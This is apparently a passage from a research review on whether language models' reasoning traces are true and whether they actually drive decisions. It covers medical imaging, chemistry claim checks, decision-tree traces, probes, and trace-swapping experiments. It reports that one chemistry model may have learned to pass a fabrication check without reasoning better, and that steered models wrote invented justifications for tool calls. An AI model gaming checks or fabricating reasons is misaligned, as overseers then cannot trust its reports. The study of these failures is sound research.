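Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 1,221 questions from VQA-RAD and 10,187 from PathVQA, a set about images of diseased tissue. One version learned from the answers alone, and others learned from parts of the trace or all of it. Each cell gives the percentage for VQA-RAD and then for PathVQA:

| Training | Accuracy | False description | False knowledge | False reasoning |
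|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 / 72.7 | 32.3 / 34.7 | 6.2 / 14.2 | 3.3 / 2.2 |
| Answers only | 82.8 / 73.6 | 28.2 / 32.8 | 5.9 / 11.6 | 3.9 / 2.3 |
| Description | 82.2 / 77.1 | 22.8 / 30.2 | 5.6 / 13.9 | 3.0 / 2.1 |
| Knowledge | 81.9 / 75.6 | 31.5 / 44.8 | 11.0 / 15.3 | 3.6 / 2.5 |
| Description and knowledge | 82.5 / 77.9 | 27.0 / 28.0 | 5.9 / 9.8 | 3.0 / 2.3 |
| Full trace | 83.7 / 78.8 | 22.6 / 27.6 | 4.2 / 7.8 | 2.7 / 2.0 |

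The full trace gave the best figure in every column. On PathVQA, it was 5.2 points more accurate than answers alone. Its 0.9-point lead on VQA-RAD means little, because that is only three answers if the test had 337 questions, as the percentages suggest.

Training on the knowledge stage alone raised accuracy on PathVQA by 2.9 points, but it also raised the share of false descriptions by 10.1 points. Accuracy would therefore have been a misleading guide to whether readers could trust the model's reasoning traces.

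The final reasoning stage had almost no errors to fix, and the full trace prevented two there on VQA-RAD. The improvement came in seeing and recalling. This makes sense if the traces work partly as captions. A stronger model wrote them from the same images, so they teach the student model what to look for in an X-ray or a tissue slide, which a yes-or-no answer can't do. On VQA-RAD, descriptions alone reduced false descriptions about as much as the full trace did.

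Some of the improvement may be stylistic, though. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote both the training traces and the references that the judge compares each stage with, so the judge may be more lenient toward a student that has picked up Qwen3.5-Plus's way of describing images. That wouldn't explain the gain in accuracy on PathVQA. Even after training, more than a fifth of the descriptions on each test contained something false. Yang and colleagues had no training data for MedXpertQA, so it is unclear how well this training would repair gaps in expert knowledge.

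Reasoning for longer does little to correct a misread image. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in the foreground of a picture. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks. That 73 per cent share depends on how the test was built, since Kelly and colleagues started from prompts that at least one of five models had failed. They also varied how much the models reasoned when answering, which is different from training a model to describe images better.

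Other recent tests find the same weakness in strong models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures from 24 models and attributes 53 per cent to perception and 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest were failures to infer something the image only implies. In *TuringSpace* (2026), where models solve visual puzzles by clicking and dragging, misreading the screen caused 57.1 per cent of the failures. The models often misread the results of their own actions too, so a second look didn't reliably help.

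### Checking chemical claims against the molecule

A program can check many chemical statements exactly, whereas medical descriptions need a judge. Li and colleagues checked claims about functional groups, small arrangements of atoms, such as a carboxylic acid, that give a molecule its typical behaviour. They used a list of rules to find the groups mentioned in a reasoning trace, then used RDKit, an open-source chemistry program, to search for each one in the molecule's structure.

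The check is deliberately lenient. When a model has to produce a molecule from a written description, a claim counts as fabricated only if the group is absent from the description, the correct molecule and the model's own answer. For a trace with $m$ claims, the unsupported share is

$$u = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(c_i)$$

where $g(c_i)$ is 1 if at least one of those sources contains the group in claim $c_i$, and 0 otherwise. A chemist reviewed 257 of the claims that the rules had picked out and confirmed 249 of them. Nobody measured how many claims the rules missed.

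Li and colleagues tested four open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on 12 kinds of task. Even the most truthful of them fabricated about one claim in seven. For one of the four, Chem-R, the figures on 3,300 written descriptions give another two-by-two table, in per cent of responses:

| | Right molecule | Wrong molecule |
|---|---|---|
| No fabricated group | 28 | 37 |
| At least one fabricated group | 13 | 22 |

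Just under a third of the right answers had a fabrication in their traces, compared with slightly more than a third of the wrong ones. A correct molecule is therefore very weak evidence that the trace is true. The 37 per cent figure needs some care because a claim passes if it fits the model's own wrong molecule, so some of those traces must describe groups that the correct molecule doesn't have.

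To find out where the fabrications come from, Li and colleagues compared four stages in the training of Chem-R, using the same prompts each time. The starting point, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fabricated 34.7 per cent of its claims. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry with reasoning traces lowered this to 22.1 per cent. The comparison included no model trained on the same chemistry problems with answers alone, so the drop may have come from learning more chemistry rather than from the reasoning traces.

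Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer left the rate at 22.6 per cent. As in the trivia experiments, this reward did nothing to discourage false statements in traces that reached the right answer. The rate fell to 4.3 per cent only when Li and colleagues continued the training with a reward that checks the claims:

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.4\,\mathbf{1}[u = 0]\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.4\left(1 - \frac{h}{100}\right) + 0.2\,r_{\text{grounded}}$$

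$$r_{\text{grounded}} = 2 \cdot \frac{\min(v, 5)}{5} \cdot \frac{v}{v+f}$$

Here $h$ is an overall hallucination score from 0 to 100, which also covers errors in the final molecule. $v$ and $f$ are the numbers of verified and fabricated groups. The second term rewards a right answer only if the trace contains no fabrication.

If the model gets the molecule right, names five real groups and gets full marks for format, its reward is $0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3$. If it invents one of the five groups, it loses the 0.4 for the answer and a little from the last two terms, which leaves about 0.74. A wrong but valid molecule can score 0.76 or more if the model names five groups that the molecule contains. The reward can therefore be higher for a wrong molecule with correctly named groups than for the right molecule with one invented group.

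The model maintained its task performance but didn't clearly improve, so the main benefit was in the reasoning traces. After this stage, between 84 and 91 per cent of them contained no detected fabrications, depending on the type of task. Li and colleagues used 80,000 examples for the extra training, but they didn't train a model with the answer-only reward on the same examples. That model's performance might have risen, in which case checking the claims would have limited the gains from the extra training, and the comparison can't show whether this happened.

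The model may also have learned to pass the check by writing the molecule first and then naming the groups in it, without reasoning any better. The share of traces that already contained the complete final molecule rose from 14 to 22 per cent. The same program supplied the reward and the final score, so both would miss inventions worded in ways its rules don't recognise. Li and colleagues ran the training once, on one model, and call it a proof of concept.

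### Traces built from a decision tree

A developer can start from reasoning that is already checkable, instead of checking claims after a model has written them. Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *ReSS* for tables of data, such as medical records and loan applications. They first train a decision tree, a simple model that reaches a label through a series of tests, such as whether the patient's glucose is above 127.5. The path through the tree completely records how it reached its decision.

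For each training row that the tree labels correctly, GPT-4.1 receives the row, its label and its path through the tree. It then writes a trace that explains, in order, what each condition on the path means for the patient or applicant, and uses no other features. Yi and colleagues also make altered copies of the rows, changing values only within the limits the path allows, so each copy keeps the same path and label.

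They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on four datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs where the method involves chance:

| Method | Alzheimer's disease | Credit risk | Diabetes | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 73.1 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.5 |
| Labels only | 73.6 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |
| Traces without a path | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.1 | 78.0 |
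| Traces from the tree's path | 75.8 | 76.7 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| The same, with altered copies | 76.1 | 77.7 | 85.7 | 82.8 |

The fourth row is the fairest comparison with label-only training, which had no altered copies. Traces from the path raised accuracy on all four datasets, by 2 to 8 points, while traces without a path raised it on two and slightly lowered it on the other two. Three of the test sets are tiny. The 2-point gain on home loans amounts to about one more correct decision among 62 applicants.

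Yi and colleagues argue that the path helps because it shows the student which features matter. The Alzheimer's data has 25 features, and there are 53,130 ways to choose five of them, so a student that has to learn the right set from labels needs many more examples. But when the researchers replaced every name with a placeholder such as "Feature A" and barred GPT-4.1 from explaining anything, the student was only about as accurate as the tree. The extra accuracy came from GPT-4.1's medical and financial explanations, which can't be checked against the path.

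The paper's hallucination measure doesn't cover those explanations either. It counts steps that mention a feature missing from the input, give a wrong value, or make a false comparison, such as calling 120 greater than 127.5. After training with the altered copies, the models made no errors of the first two kinds, and false comparisons appeared in 0.2 to 1.8 per cent of steps. These rates are low, but Yi and colleagues don't report them for the student trained without a path, so we can't tell whether the tree reduced hallucination.

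Such a measure can miss errors like the one in a trace that GPT-4.1 wrote without a path. A diabetes record lists the patient's insulin as 0, and GPT-4.1 wrote that undetectable insulin may point to severe damage to the cells that produce it. In this well-known dataset, a zero in that column almost certainly means that nobody recorded a value. The trace would still pass all three checks, because it names a real feature and quotes its value correctly.

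Two further measures test whether the features named in a trace matter to the decision. For sufficiency, Yi and colleagues change up to four features that the trace doesn't mention to "unknown" and have the model decide again. Accuracy should hold steady. For necessity, they do the same to features that the trace mentions, and accuracy should fall. The models trained on the tree's paths showed both results on all four datasets. With traces written without a path, hiding the mentioned features lowered accuracy much less, and on the Alzheimer's data it sometimes lowered accuracy less than hiding the unmentioned features did.

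The comparison favours short explanations. Alzheimer's traces written without a path mentioned 14 features on average, so hiding four left ten, whereas hiding four from a five-step path removes nearly all of it. The main models were also trained on altered copies with "unknown" values, but only for features outside the path, which should make their decisions more stable in the sufficiency test. Both tests change the input, so they don't show whether the written reasons themselves affect the decision.

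Checking a trace line by line does not always reveal a wrong decision. One 23-year-old patient in the diabetes test set had a glucose reading of 179, a body mass index of 44.1 and high blood pressure. The decision tree used these facts and wrongly classified her as "non-diabetic", while the fine-tuned model went through the same conditions and correctly concluded "diabetic". All the conditions were true of her, so checking them would not have distinguished the wrong decision from the right one.

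## Deciding whether to speak, and whether the written reasons matter

Every statement in a reasoning trace can be true even if the trace did not influence the decision. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent look for that influence in an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. Silence is usually right, but the assistant should speak if, for example, the group has accepted an incorrect deadline. If it interrupts when there is nothing to correct or add, its decision has no support in the conversation.

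Most of the experiments use Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The main test has 400 decision points from synthetic conversations. The reported rates are consistent with 38 points where the assistant should speak and 362 where it should stay silent, and the counts below are based on that split. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for speaking and for silence, so both count equally even though the assistant should rarely speak. The last two rows show what two simple strategies would score.

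| Model | Needless interventions, of 362 | Missed interventions, of 38 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 358 (98.9%) | 1 (2.6%) | 0.096 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 84 (23.2%) | 22 (57.9%) | 0.536 |
| Label-only training, answering directly | 100 (27.6%) | 3 (7.9%) | 0.620 |
| Label-only training, reasoning first | 226 (62.4%) | 9 (23.7%) | 0.367 |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning first | 119 (32.9%) | 15 (39.5%) | 0.520 |
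| Never speaking | 0 | 38 | 0.475 |
| Speaking at 100 random points | about 90 | about 28 | 0.479 |

### Better judgement or more silence?

Without reasoning, the untrained model spoke at 395 of the 400 points, so it was hardly making a decision at all. With reasoning, it spoke at 100 points, and 84 of those interventions were needless. Speaking at 100 random points would produce about 90 needless interventions, so nearly all of the drop came from speaking less often. The model did show better judgement than chance, because it made 16 needed interventions and random speaking would make between nine and ten.

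Speaking at random at the new rate would also have produced about 87 per cent of the rise in macro-F1 from 0.096 to 0.536. The model's six or seven catches beyond the random average are probably not luck, since that is about 2.5 standard deviations above it. But there were only 38 chances to speak, so the 95 per cent interval for the missed rate is wide, from roughly 42 to 74 per cent.

The untrained model may also be better at telling when to speak than its direct answers show. Mendi and Bent don't report how well it ranks the decision points when it answers directly. If its probability of speaking is slightly higher at the points where it should speak, a stricter threshold would have cut the interruptions without any reasoning.

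Reasoning doesn't always make a model speak less, either. When GPT-5.1 was prompted to reason, its needless interventions rose from 47.3 to 73.2 per cent and its missed ones fell from 31.2 to 18.8 per cent.

### Training on labels, with and without a trace in view

Label-only training clearly improved the model's judgement. The trained model caught 19 more of the needed interventions than the untrained model did with reasoning, and made only 16 more needless ones. But the training also damaged the model's reasoning mode, which then scored 0.367, below the score for never speaking. Reasoning had also hurt the label-only models that judged persuasive images.

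Mendi and Bent then tried to train the decision without disturbing the reasoning. The model wrote its own traces, and they kept those that ended in the right decision and masked the trace from the loss. They chose not to have a model write reasons for a known label, because such reasons would be justifications after the fact. The trained model still reasoned on about 99 per cent of test items, but its decisions got worse:

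| Share of training examples where speaking is right | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.536 |
| 13% | 0.455 |
| 38% | 0.372 |
| 50% | 0.357 |

The paper attributes the decline to training sets with too many interventions, which make the model speak too readily. That explains the last two rows well, and the model's ability to rank the decision points hardly changed (its AUROC was 0.637 before training and 0.66 after training on the 50 per cent mix). But the score also fell by 0.081 with the 13 per cent mix, which has the same share of interventions as the full dataset, so the paper's statement that performance stayed stable with that mix doesn't fit the table.

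The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the choice of examples. The model already gets all of them right, so they contain no corrections for its confident mistakes. The masked loss also provides little training signal, because the model already gives the right decision a probability near 1 after a trace that supports it.

### When every sample agrees

Reinforcement learning can use cases that the model gets wrong, but GRPO compares each sample with its group's average, so it learns nothing when all eight samples make the same decision. If each sample is right with probability $p$ and the samples are independent, the chance of such a unanimous group is

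$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

This probability is under 1 per cent at $p = 0.5$ but 85 per cent at $p = 0.02$, so a model that is nearly always wrong on a prompt rarely learns from it. By the same calculation, *DRIFT* (2026) finds that at least 83.2 per cent of groups carry a signal when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8.

In *Why2Speak*, about 15 of every 16 groups were unanimous, and neither of the two rewards tested moved macro-F1 clearly away from 0.536. Mendi and Bent then doubled the group size, made sampling more random and trained for longer. Only about 3 in 16 groups were unanimous in this run, but the model did no better. Unanimity therefore can't fully explain the failure, unless the remaining unanimous groups contain the mistakes that matter most. The researchers tracked this run on just 60 test items, so they could easily have missed a modest gain.

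*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends rewards with a range of values, or an algorithm that rejects groups whose decisions are all the same. Penalising the two kinds of mistake differently wouldn't be enough, because identical decisions would still earn identical rewards. When Mendi and Bent penalised missed interventions more heavily, the rate of misses fell to 15.8 per cent, but the rate of needless interventions rose to 79.0 per cent.

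### Reading the decision from the model's internal state

To find out when the model decides, Mendi and Bent trained probes to predict its decision from its internal state. Before any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664. A simple classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the internal state revealed little beyond the text. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning trace, then reached 0.976 at the end. In the label-only model, which answers directly, a probe reached 0.997 as soon as the model had read the prompt.

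Comparing the probe with a text classifier guards against concluding that a model has already decided when the prompt merely makes the answer easy to guess. Each test also had to stay within one type of conversation, because many of the silent examples in the full dataset come from ordinary background dialogue, and a probe could score well by recognising where an example came from. Plain accuracy would also be misleading, because a probe that always predicted silence would usually be right.

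Even with these controls, the jump at the end is hard to interpret because, as in the tests with unanswerable questions, the probe may only be detecting what the model has already written. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examines a related problem using puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in its reasoning, a probe identified that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time. At the same position, a probe for the final answer was right only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to chance. A probe can therefore detect the word the model is about to write even when the model hasn't settled on an answer.

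Another experiment found the opposite. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice knowledge questions, the final answer was much easier to read with a probe than the next candidate was. The task, model and probe all differed from the first experiment, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

### Removing or replacing the trace

Probes can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A more direct test changes the reasoning trace and checks whether the decision changes. When Mendi and Bent cut the traces in half, 27.7 per cent of the decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3 per cent changed, nearly all of them from silence to speaking. Without its usual reasoning, the model reverted to its default of speaking almost every time, so the changes after cutting don't necessarily show that it relied on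 the missing half.

The raw figure thus mixes two effects, losing the content of the reasoning and losing the reasoning mode. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to train for faithful reasoning, measures how much a model relies on its trace by the share of decisions that change under filler. By that measure, this model would seem to rely heavily on its reasons. Mendi and Bent instead attribute only the 12.6-point gap between the two tests to the content. Even this estimate may be too high, because half a real trace could keep the model in its reasoning mode better than filler does. Half a trace from a different conversation would be a stricter control.

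They also tried to reward reliance on the trace by adding a bonus for correct decisions that changed when they cut the trace short. The bonus made no clear difference. It used the raw figure, so a model could earn it by depending on the presence of a trace rather than its content. Results also varied widely between training runs by chance. Three runs with the plain accuracy reward gave gaps of 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points, so comparing a single run of each reward could have supported almost any conclusion.

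Measuring how much each reasoning step raises the probability of the decision didn't work either, because that probability was close to 1 whether the reasoning was present, missing or corrupted.

### Deciding before reasoning

Other evidence suggests that a model can lean strongly towards a decision before it writes anything. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call a tool. A probe of the internal state just before the first reasoning token predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Predictions became less accurate early in the trace and recovered by the end. The prediction made before reasoning matched the one at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

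The main results include no text-only classifier like the one in *Why2Speak*, and these prompts may make the answer obvious. Some offer no tools, and others offer only tools that don't fit the request, so much of what the probe detects could be that obvious answer.

The second experiment tests whether the early signal has any effect. The researchers averaged the internal states before tool calls ($\mu_{\text{tool}}$) and before other responses ($\mu_{\text{none}}$), then added a multiple of the difference to the model's state $h$:

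$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{none}})$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushes it away. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed under the strongest push, out of 100 examples in each direction:

| Model | Benchmark | From calling to not calling | From not calling to calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
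| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A push in an unrelated direction changed no decisions, so the effect isn't just damage from disturbing the model. The experiment shows that the original direction affects the decision. But because the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its trace, it doesn't show that the decision was fixed before the reasoning began.

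The steered traces often contained made-up support for the new decision. In one example, the user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", and the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play the song. With steering, it reasons that the user must want the volume tool and sets the volume to 100. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, two other language models that classified the changes agreed on 58 cases where steering had produced a tool call, and in 53 of them the trace contained invented facts, settings or user intentions. Both the decisions and the reasons for them were hallucinated in these cases, although the researchers caused this artificially.

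### How the trace can matter when the model leans early

Yaldiz and colleagues found that nearly all decisions followed a trace swapped in from another question. This doesn't necessarily contradict the early signal, because the two experiments test different links, although one might expect a model that has already decided to give the same answer whichever trace it reads. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. An early leaning can act through the trace by influencing which argument the model writes, and the model can then base its decision on that argument.

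Suppose the trace ends up where the model first leaned with probability $a$, and the decision follows the trace with probability $b$. For a choice between two options, the early leaning matches the final decision with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

With $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.98$, this is about 84 per cent. If a researcher swaps in a trace for the other option, 98 per cent of decisions follow it. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model. The steering results also fit this account, because reasoning shouldn't make the model easier to steer if the trace had no effect on the decision. The same steering changed only 18 to 29 per cent of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it answered without reasoning, fewer than with reasoning in every comparison.

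The swapped traces also stated their conclusions. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested the effect of a final statement by giving models correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with a wrong answer at the end. Models of 3 to 7 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer in 63 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. The swap experiment used models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it may overstate how closely larger models follow a trace. When the models wrote their own solutions, fewer than 5 per cent of answers were settled early, which suggests that the working still mattered as they wrote it.

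How much the trace matters also depends on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a correct solution by Gemma-2-9B and had the model continue from there. The final answer became wrong in 3.9 per cent of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge and 40.9 per cent on a set of harder reasoning problems. These tests used different kinds of alteration, but the rate also rose when only numbers were changed, from 3.9 per cent on the easy problems to 64.5 per cent on harder arithmetic. A model that can get the answer directly from the question can ignore a bad step. Choosing a tool may often be that easy, but choosing when to speak was hard for Qwen3-8B, and the early signal for that choice was weak.

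### Learning from traces with wrong answers

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that training on traces with wrong answers often helps, which is surprising if decisions often follow the trace. They fine-tuned small models on solutions written by people, on Gemma-2-27B solutions that reached the right answer, and on Gemma-2-27B solutions that reached a wrong one. The table gives the best accuracy during training, in per cent. MBPP is a set of programming tasks, and in Countdown the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target.

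| Student | Test | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MATH | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MBPP | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |

On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 25 per cent before training when given four worked examples, so the wrong-answer traces did improve it. The gains on MATH are much less certain. Chandra and colleagues report the best score from each run. Llama-3.1-8B's average MATH score over training was 15 per cent with wrong-answer traces and 17 per cent with human solutions.

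A wrong answer often comes from one slip in an otherwise sound solution. The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B and found only minor problems in six. Four of ten right-answer traces had faulty reasoning, including one that reached the correct number by double-counting. Traces from a related model may also suit the student better than human prose. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MATH rose from 30 to 37 per cent when Gemma-2-27B reworded the human solutions. Zhao and Yan also got gains from having students rewrite their traces.

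A larger study supports the idea that students learn a way of working. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found that training on wrong-answer traces gave 94.7 per cent of the improvement in mathematics that training on right-answer traces gave. The students even improved on the training problems, so they hadn't simply memorised the wrong answers. Models also improved after training on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight.

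That last result casts doubt on the explanation for the failure of masked training in *Why2Speak*. Easy cases can teach a model something if it also learns to write the trace, so the mask may have contributed to the failure. The tasks differ greatly, though, and Yu and colleagues used traces from another model. Some of their gains may also come from learning to present answers readably. Before training, two of the student models scored 14 and 16 per cent on a four-option science test where guessing gives 25, which suggests they often failed to give a readable answer.

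This doesn't mean developers can ignore errors. When Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B entirely on deliberately absurd solutions, such as one that multiplied by the square root of the number of lemons, its accuracy on MATH fell to 8 per cent. On Countdown, right-answer traces were more than twice as good as wrong-answer ones. Wrong-answer traces could do more damage when a model is trained to choose between two labels, which neither study did in its main experiments. Wrong answers to mathematics problems are spread across many numbers, whereas a wrong "speak" label always trains the model towards the opposite of the right decision.

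Traces that end in right answers can also harm the student model trained on them. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares traces written with and without the answer in view. Showing the teacher model the answer lowered the student's accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems by 16.2 points, mainly because some traces stated the answer early instead of working it out. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss.

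A student model can also learn the form of an argument without the knowledge behind it. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's traces for medical exam questions. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 74.7 to 84.1 per cent and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.096 to 0.034, but the share of reasoning steps containing a factual error rose from 30.6 to 50.3 per cent. Two clinical experts, blind to which model had written each step, found a smaller increase of about 13 points. Even on questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly both before and after training, the share of false steps rose from 22.1 to 37.5 per cent. Yang and colleagues found the opposite for medical images, where training on full traces reduced false statements. Their judge may have favoured the trained student's style, whereas Jiang and colleagues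 told theirs to ignore style.
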